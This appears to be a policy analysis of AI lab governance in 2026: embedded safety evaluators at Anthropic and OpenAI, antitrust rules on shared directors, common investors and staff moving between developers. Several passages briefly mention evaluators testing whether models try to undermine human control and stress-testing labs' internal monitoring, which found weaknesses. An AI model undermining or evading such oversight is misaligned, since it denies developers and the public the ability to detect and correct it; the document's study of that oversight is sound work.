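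Evaluators quickly set out what they thought the promise should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, welcomed support for embedding from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The letter asks companies to give evaluators the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. It says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and their pay must not depend on what they find. They should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, with only temporary redactions for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It also calls for several evaluators with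 different expertise, and for protection against lawsuits or loss of funding over unflattering findings.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It was in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was a target in the incident named after it.

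*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

OpenAI took a month longer. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. The table compares the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

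| Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then its monitoring | The first assessment covers one selected training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
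| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee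 who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial.

These restrictions matter because evaluators often don't know what to ask for. Von Arx points out that employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. Evaluators who see only the documents they request, and speak mainly to people the company has approved, could carefully investigate the wrong problem.

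OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and said it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may be retreating from that pledge, but hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

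The programme is more than ceremonial adoption, because six people who spend four months examining training data and unreleased models can learn things that no outsider could learn from a finished product. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and the two expect a more complete assessment in early 2027. Still, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day and then took two months to agree to a narrower version of it, a difference that the pledge dates alone would not show.

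### What eleven weeks at Anthropic produced

METR's assessment at Anthropic, which began in August, shows that an evaluator can learn a lot even when the public may see little of the evidence. METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there until 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

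METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models even during this assessment, though most of the assessment took place before the October announcement.

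Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would defeat the purpose of the assessment. But the redactions also mean that readers must trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

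METR won the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which they often wouldn't from a company's own summary.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta gave METR private information and access to internal models for the pilot in early 2026. METR's list of its work up to early November includes no embedded exercise at Google, Meta or xAI, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI had both called for embedded evaluators in September. The list covers only METR's work, so other evaluators may have worked at these companies. On METR's record alone, Google and Meta have given evaluators about as much access as OpenAI had by the spring, and xAI has given less.

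A lack of contact with evaluators probably does not explain the difference, because Google and Meta had already worked with METR and knew whom to ask and what an assessment involved. Anthropic and OpenAI had each made a specific public pledge and had recently disclosed incidents involving their own agents. Either the pledges or the disclosed incidents could have made them more willing to admit outsiders.

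### One broker, several developers

METR seems to have carried at least one method, its stress test of internal monitoring, from one developer to another. After the test at Anthropic in March 2026, METR said it hoped to do similar work elsewhere. In October it reported on a test of the same kind and length at OpenAI, this time with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The testers again found new weaknesses.

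METR probably brought the method from Anthropic to OpenAI, since it ran such similar exercises at both. OpenAI may still have decided to test its monitoring because of its own incidents rather than METR's work at Anthropic. It has since preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitoring.

Contract terms can spread in the same way. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which should help other evaluators compare their terms and ask for better ones.

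METR is much less free to pass on what it learns about a company. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name so that colleagues cannot easily tell which developer they are working with. METR also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the four companies in its report. These precautions help persuade rivals to admit the same evaluator, but they also mean that METR probably cannot give Anthropic the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's conditional commitments require, unless the competitors agree to publish it.

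Sharing evaluators also means sharing their mistakes. Suppose that the models of five developers all have the same dangerous flaw, and that any one evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. If five evaluators work independently, one at each company, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. If one evaluator uses the same method everywhere, and the method either works at all five companies or at none, the chance is 20%. The figures are invented, but they show what is at stake. The shared evaluator is actually less likely to miss the flaw somewhere, since five independent evaluators have a 67% chance of at least one miss. But with independent evaluators somebody will almost certainly find it, and can warn the others.

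Hiring several evaluators helps only if they sometimes examine the same thing. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly study different subjects, so one may not notice another's mistake. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators explain where their conclusions differ, but evaluators who study different subjects will have few differences to explain. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch, as cited by EconoTimes, that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

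### Can evaluators be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

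METR tries to protect its independence mainly through how it is funded. It relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not need developers' fees to survive. It does accept extensive free use of the companies' models for evaluations, research and engineering. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has said that METR must understand the newest safety research to judge the companies' arguments, which means hiring people who might otherwise work for those companies. If so, evaluators who know the subject will tend to have some personal ties to the developers they evaluate.

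Funding is not the only concern, because METR also needs access. In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledged that its work depended on good relationships with them. For this reason, it offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims matters little, but avoiding comparisons does more harm, because a report that showed which company was furthest behind would be more useful to readers.

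METR has nonetheless published doubts about a company that gives it access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also published its original and updated reviews of the same section in Anthropic's February report, with an appendix on the differences.

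The November review is some evidence that a developer will tolerate public doubts. But METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, and other developers may not respond as Anthropic has. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like ordinary contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that it values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer impartially.

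The evaluators do not claim that embedding is enough. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not see as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to offer embedding in addition to public disclosure and wider access for researchers.

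Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, who have legal authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in legislation. A legal duty to admit them could stop a developer from ending an awkward assessment, but a developer that could still choose its evaluators would keep some influence over them.

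## Who sits on the boards and who owns the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic

An evaluator can warn a board about a model, but the directors decide how to respond. Anyone who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic could describe one company's safety practices to the other and then vote to adopt them, as directors did with the poison pill. American antitrust law bars competitors from sharing directors. It restricts shared shareholders far less, and at least 95 investors have put money into both companies.

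### The ban on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act makes it illegal for one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. According to *Anticompetitive Directors*, a 2025 law review article by Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, the ban applied that year to companies with more than $51.4 million in assets. It exempts companies with less than $5.14 million in sales, and pairs of companies whose competing business makes up less than 2% of their sales. Holding both positions is illegal even if nobody proves that it did harm, because Congress wanted to remove the temptation to collude.

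OpenAI and Anthropic are far above these limits. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). But the ban has several gaps that matter for AI developers.

The legal ban on competitors sharing directors covers only seats that a person holds at the same time, so a director can leave one company and join its rival. It also allows a company to share a director with its supplier. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell computing power to AI developers and also compete with them, which makes it harder to classify them as suppliers or competitors. Some courts have ruled that two parent companies are not competitors merely because their subsidiaries compete. Miles and colleagues think those courts were wrong, but the question could come up in AI because a non-profit foundation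 controls OpenAI's business and Alphabet owns Google DeepMind.

The largest gap concerns investment firms, which might put a different partner on each of two rivals' boards so that no individual serves on both. In the 1970s a federal court called it a "novel theory" that a bank could count as a director through its employees, and declined to settle the question without a trial. In 2003 a court accepted a version of the theory for directors who act as an investor's agents. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust enforcement, also endorse the theory, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

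Enforcement has been rare and lenient. In 2009 the FTC objected to Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, serving on Apple's board, and he resigned. Both agencies forced several more resignations in 2022. A resignation usually ends the case, and the companies keep whatever they gained before it.

### How often companies break the rule

Miles and colleagues looked for violations among 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America, using data from PitchBook, which tracks investments and lists each company's competitors. They found 2,309 companies (3.1%) that shared a director with a direct competitor. The true rate is probably higher because PitchBook's lists of directors are incomplete. They include an average of 3.5 directors per company, while even small publicly traded companies have about eight. Among the 21,294 companies with at least five known directors,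 1,730 (8.1%) shared one with a competitor. The rate for information technology companies in this group was 9.5%.

Some of these ties are legal. The data include advisers and observers as well as full directors, and the researchers counted two companies as competitors if PitchBook listed either as a rival of the other, so a start-up could count as a competitor of Google even if Google did not see it as one. Still, the ban clearly does not stop companies from sharing directors, and ties through investment firms are even more common. Of the companies with at least five known directors, 9.9% had a director whose colleague at the same investment firm sat on a competitor's board.

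Investors also help explain the ordinary shared directors. In 36% of those cases, the director worked for an investor with money in both companies. Such a director has a reason to want both companies to prosper, which is easier if they compete less. Miles and colleagues cite a study in which the probability that two companies colluded was about 13% if they shared a director or officer and 1.2% if they did not. They could not show that the directors in their own data had helped companies collude.

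Another study they cite found that fewer employees moved between two companies once the companies shared a director. If the same happened in AI, a shared director might carry some safety practices between companies, but fewer might spread through employees who change jobs.

In *Overlapping Directors as a Competition Problem*, Lemley and Van Loo suggest letting companies ask the antitrust agencies to approve a director in advance. They are also open to relaxing the ban for young companies in fields with very few experts. AI safety is such a field, but OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer young companies in the relevant sense.

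### Three people with a foot in two companies

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and served on OpenAI's until March 2023. In a January 2025 report, the FTC flagged problems with a director who sat on both boards, according to Miles and colleagues, but Hoffman had left OpenAI's board almost two years earlier. A shared director can be lawful at first and become unlawful as the companies' products converge, and it is unclear when this arrangement would have become a problem. OpenAI had almost nothing to sell when Microsoft first invested in 2019, and Microsoft did not name it as a competitor in an annual report until 2024.

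Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, is a senior executive and director of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. BlackRock funds took part in Anthropic's fundraising in September 2025, so BlackRock profits if Anthropic does well. This tie between the two developers is weak. Ogunlesi does not sit on Anthropic's board, and BlackRock's small shareholding gives it little reason to know how Anthropic tests its models, so he would have little to pass on to OpenAI.

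Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center is where METR began, is a much better candidate for carrying a safety practice between the two companies. He left OpenAI in 2021, became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, and stepped down the following year. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, as Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Christiano wrote at the time that he saw a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near future, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce it enough.

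Christiano has therefore helped to oversee both companies, two years apart, which Section 8 does not prohibit. His appointment became public only days before Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, and METR was one of the four that OpenAI later chose. Neither decision shows that Christiano influenced OpenAI, because Altman was matching a promise Dario Amodei made the same day, and OpenAI had worked with METR since early 2023. Evidence of his influence would have to be an action that neither a rival's announcement nor OpenAI's earlier habits would explain, such as the committee holding back a model on grounds he had argued for before he joined.

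### The two boards

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its directors included Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor, a software executive. The board also included Ogunlesi, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the safety committee.

David Vélez, founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY, joined OpenAI's board in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027. *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026) reports that both sit on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls. Vélez was once a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which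 has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Vince was once chief risk officer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Most AI developers' safety frameworks had no chief risk officer in 2025, so Vince could bring this practice to OpenAI more easily from outside the industry than from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes several classes of stock with different powers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee. The directors chosen by the Trust include Jay Kreps,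 a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

Anthropic's founders hold a single share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela chairs the board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, because together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That may be a little harsh, since the Trust can now demand outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. But a trustee who wanted to bring in a costly practice from OpenAI would need the founders to agree, or at least not to resist.

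### The investors in both companies

Venture capital firms used to avoid backing direct competitors. A firm would buy a large stake in one company, take a seat on its board and advise it, which made it hard for its partners to do the same for a rival. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) describes how OpenAI's and Anthropic's need for money weakened this custom.

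In June 2026 *WIRED* counted roughly 90 investors that had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, as NDTV reported. They made up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's. Many had also backed xAI. By September the count was at least 95, according to *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a *New York Times* article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both counts rely on PitchBook, whose records of private deals are incomplete, so the higher count may not mean that five more investors had backed both companies. The list also includes people who bought shares second-hand from employees or early backers and may never have spoken to either company.

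A few large firms had still invested in only one of the two companies. Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures had backed OpenAI, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst had backed Anthropic.

In 2023 Dario Amodei visited Guy Oseary, a Hollywood talent manager whose firm, Sound Ventures, already owned part of OpenAI. Oseary liked what he heard, and Sound Ventures got permission from both Amodei and Altman before investing in Anthropic. An investor who needs a chief executive's permission to buy shares has little bargaining power to demand a new safety policy afterwards.

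The Philadelphia Inquirer lists four large technology companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, as investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, puts Microsoft's commitment to Anthropic at $5 billion and Nvidia's at $10 billion. Amazon and Google had the largest known stakes in Anthropic, and were expected to own 14.7% and 13.7% after the sale of shares to the public (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

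### What a shareholder can actually do

An investor's influence depends on the rights attached to its stake as well as its size. Amazon and Google together were due to own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares generally carry no voting rights. Spark Capital led an earlier funding round, and its investor Yasmin Razavi joined Anthropic's board, which gave her a vote on the company's decisions and access to its plans.

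| What the investor has | What it allows | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes | A share of gains and losses | Amazon and Google at Anthropic |
| Information rights | Private accounts and forecasts, if the contract provides them | Often large investors in private companies |
| Shares with votes | A say in electing some directors and in other general matters | Buyers of Anthropic's ordinary listed shares, whom the founders can outvote |
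| A board seat | Confidential plans, and a vote on them | Razavi, when she joined Anthropic's board |
| A contract the company depends on | The threat of worse terms or withdrawal | Cloud providers |

The last row may matter more than the others. Customers who bought through cloud providers' online marketplaces accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A cloud provider could require Anthropic to adopt a particular safeguard as a condition of selling Claude, even if it owned no shares in the company. It could also use that power to press for a faster release.

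Information rights are a weaker tool, because they usually cover finances and not safety testing. Most of the 95 shared investors probably have little more than these rights, and many have less.

### Who got their way in November 2023

Investors' strongest known intervention in the governance of an AI developer was at OpenAI, where they used hardly any formal rights. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors owed their duty to the organisation's mission, not to its investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no director on the board, and learned of the decision only just before the public did.

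Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the board's decision to remove Altman put the deal in doubt. Thrive and other backers pressed for his return over the weekend, and some investors looked into suing the board. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned.

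Reuters reported that the board had also approached Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies, and that he had declined. A merger would have brought Anthropic's safety practices into OpenAI faster than any shared director could. It would also have left one fewer independent developer to compare with the others.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the four directors who had removed him, left the board. D'Angelo, the fourth, stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

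The directors' reasons for removing Altman are disputed, so it is not clear that investors defeated a safety-minded board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the breakdown in trust is hard to separate from concerns about safety.

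It is clearer that the investors pushed to restore the chief executive and protect the company's value, against directors who had used the one strong power OpenAI's structure gave them. This doesn't mean the investors opposed safety work, and they may have believed that a leaderless OpenAI would be more dangerous. But nothing suggests they asked for stronger safeguards in return for their support. Very few investors owned part of both developers at the time, so the episode is evidence of how investors act in a crisis, not of which practices they carry from one company to another.

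The employees were probably the decisive factor in Altman's return to OpenAI. Microsoft's job offer would have meant little if they had been unwilling to go, and the planned share sale gave many of them a financial reason to want him back. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's rules, founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so the kind of alliance that overturned OpenAI's board would have formal power at Anthropic. The large technology investors in Anthropic have no ordinary votes.

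### Would an owner of the whole industry want more caution?

In theory, investors who own shares in both developers should have done more for safety at OpenAI than they did. A shareholder in only one developer gains when it takes customers from a rival, but a shareholder in both gains nothing from that and may lose money if the competition forces both to spend more or release products too early. An investor with holdings across the whole economy has an even stronger reason to worry, because a disaster caused by one developer would damage the investor's other holdings.

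Economists who study common ownership, in which investors own shares in several competitors, usually treat the weaker competition it can cause as a problem. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu examined US airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). Large fund managers owned shares in most of the major airlines, and the mix of owners on a route changed as airlines entered or left it and as the funds traded. They estimated that ticket prices on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had had separate owners. They also estimated the effect using BlackRock's 2009 merger with another large fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, because it changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with ticket prices.

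Their measure assumes that a company's managers care about each shareholder in proportion to the shareholder's votes. If shareholder *i* has a fraction *v* of the votes in company A and owns a fraction *a* of A and *b* of its rival B, then A's managers value a dollar of B's profit at

*w* = Σ *vᵢbᵢ* / Σ *vᵢaᵢ*

dollars of their own. Suppose that a founder owns 10% of A and nothing of B, that a fund owns 10% of each, and that the other shareholders are too scattered to matter. If votes follow ownership, *w* is 0.01/0.02, so A's managers treat a dollar of B's profit as worth 50 cents. If the founder instead has 50.1% of the votes and the others share the rest in proportion to their holdings, the fund's votes fall to about 5.5% and *w* to about 10 cents. If the fund's shares have no votes at all, *w* is zero.

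The invented company resembles Anthropic in the last two cases. According to this theory, Amazon's and Google's shares would not make Anthropic compete any less hard, however many they owned, and the founders' control would weaken the effect of other investors' shares. The theory allows for a larger effect at a company whose investors have ordinary votes.

The airline result is disputed. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reexamined the data. According to Miles and colleagues, they found that the link with prices may come from measurement choices and from airlines' market shares. The measure combines ownership with market share, and an airline's market share on a route can be related to its prices for reasons unrelated to who owns it. Miles and colleagues add that nobody has established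 how passive fund managers would get airlines to compete less. They consider venture capital firms a more plausible channel because these firms put their own people on boards.

### Small stakes and large disasters

The argument about the whole economy has a different weakness, which some invented numbers make clear. Suppose that skipping a safeguard would raise a developer's value by $10 billion, but would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that wiped 20% off all other shares, worth $60 trillion. The expected loss to the other companies is

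0.001 × 0.2 × $60 trillion = $12 billion.

A fund that owns 5% of everything would gain $500 million from the developer and expect to lose $600 million elsewhere. It should object, even though the developer's other owners would be pleased. A fund with 5% of the developer but only 1% of everything else would expect to lose $120 million elsewhere, so it would come out $380 million ahead and should keep quiet. Most venture capital firms are closer to the second fund, because they make concentrated bets.

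Even the first fund may do nothing. It would be $100 million better off if the developer kept the safeguard, but that money belongs to the fund's clients. If the manager charges them 0.1% of their assets a year, it would earn about $100,000 more annually, which would barely pay for one specialist to study the question. Every other diversified fund would benefit from a campaign to keep the safeguard without paying for it. The manager could also lose business if the developer's executives resented the interference.

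The calculation also assumes that investors can estimate the risk. The developers themselves disagree about it, and a fund that relies on their published reports will seldom know enough to contradict them. An investor who is unsure whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 does not know which side to take, since at 1 in 10,000 the expected loss to the rest of the market is only $1.2 billion. Shareholders count only changes in the value of shares, so a disaster that killed many people but left markets mostly intact would barely affect their calculation.

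Investors who own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic could still prefer a slower race for purely financial reasons, because the two companies spend enormous sums to keep up with each other. Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing power as of late 2026, according to Rijo. But many of these investors were hoping for large gains from stock market listings and may have expected a slowdown to lower the share price. Those who feared that a third developer would overtake both companies would have had another reason not to call for one.

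### Safety practices that came with an investment

The best-documented safety practice to come out of an investment is the joint Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review OpenAI's most capable models before Microsoft used them. The arrangement depended on a close commercial partnership, so a fund with a small stake could hardly have created it. The board reviewed GPT-4, but *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of the model in India without the board's prior approval. Microsoft disputed this at first and later confirmed it.

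There is no comparable evidence that a shared investor has carried a practice from OpenAI to Anthropic or the reverse. Press accounts of the 95 shared investors discuss conflicts of interest and expected profits, but none describes an investor urging one company to adopt the other's safeguards. Since investors usually make such requests in private, the lack of reports is weak evidence that it never happened.

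Jaan Tallinn is the investor one would most expect to have tried to spread safety practices between developers. He helped to create Skype, knew the subject of AI well, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute because of his concern about it. He invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large round of funding. But Anthropic's founders already agreed with him about safety, which is probably why they and Tallinn chose each other.

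Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 gave many more investors a stake and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised before, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing required Anthropic to describe its risks to buyers, and Rijo reports that it added text on AI safety in an amended filing. Mowshowitz thinks the original filing played down both the dangers and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic had already taken both positions in public, and the filing gives no sign that shareholders had asked for them.

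Listed companies face pressure from shareholder proposals that private companies do not. In 2023 and 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital put similar proposals to the shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, asking each company to report on the risks of misinformation from its AI, a milder danger than those in the safety frameworks. All three companies opposed the proposals, and all the proposals failed. The founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, as they do at Anthropic.

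## What staff carry when they move between OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals

Employees can put more pressure on an AI developer than most of its shareholders can. In 2023, a threat by OpenAI's staff to leave helped bring back Sam Altman. Employees who leave can take their knowledge to a competitor, including things that no safety framework mentions, such as which tests give misleading results. Researchers often move between the leading developers, but it is hard to find a safety practice that a researcher clearly brought from one to another.

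### What a new leader can change

Kraatz and Moore (2002), in *Executive migration and institutional change*, studied American liberal arts colleges in the 1970s and 1980s, when many were deciding whether to add professional programmes. These programmes were controversial because they seemed to betray the purpose of a liberal education. Colleges were more likely to add them under presidents who had recently come from a college that already had such programmes, or who had come from a lower-status college.

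Leaders may therefore bring either know-how or different values. A president who has overseen a professional programme knows how to set one up. A president from a less prestigious college may lack that experience but probably cares less about what prestigious colleges consider proper. The equivalents at an AI developer would be someone who knows how to run a biology evaluation and someone who thinks it normal to delay a profitable product.

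A weakness of the college study is that colleges do not choose presidents at random. Trustees who already wanted to offer a business degree might have looked for a president who had run one. Presidents also have authority over a whole college, while most people who move between AI developers lead at most a team. The study is therefore a better guide to what Anthropic's founders could do than to what a newly hired researcher could.

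### Four moves

| Who moved | What they had done | What followed at the new employer | What followed at the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues, from OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 | Led research, safety and policy | Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023 | OpenAI published its own three months later |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic, May 2024 | Co-led the Superalignment team | He started a team with a very similar agenda | OpenAI disbanded Superalignment |
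| John Schulman, OpenAI to Anthropic, August 2024 | Co-founded OpenAI and took over its alignment research after Leike | He left after about six months | OpenAI lost its third alignment leader in about three months |
| Dylan Scandinaro, Anthropic to OpenAI, February 2026 | Worked on safety for nine months | He filled OpenAI's vacant post of head of preparedness | No known change |

The Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they thought it was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). They could not have taken a safety framework with them, since no developer had one. Anthropic published its policy almost three years later, with METR's help. The founders seem to have brought values rather than a procedure, and they chose colleagues who shared those values. OpenAI continued its safety work after they left. If Anthropic's policy influenced OpenAI's in 2023,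 it did so without anyone returning to OpenAI.

Leike took a specific line of work with him to Anthropic. He and Ilya Sutskever had led Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. That December, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Leike announced that his new team at Anthropic would continue this research and also work on supervising AI and automating alignment research. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that the job sounded almost identical to his old one.

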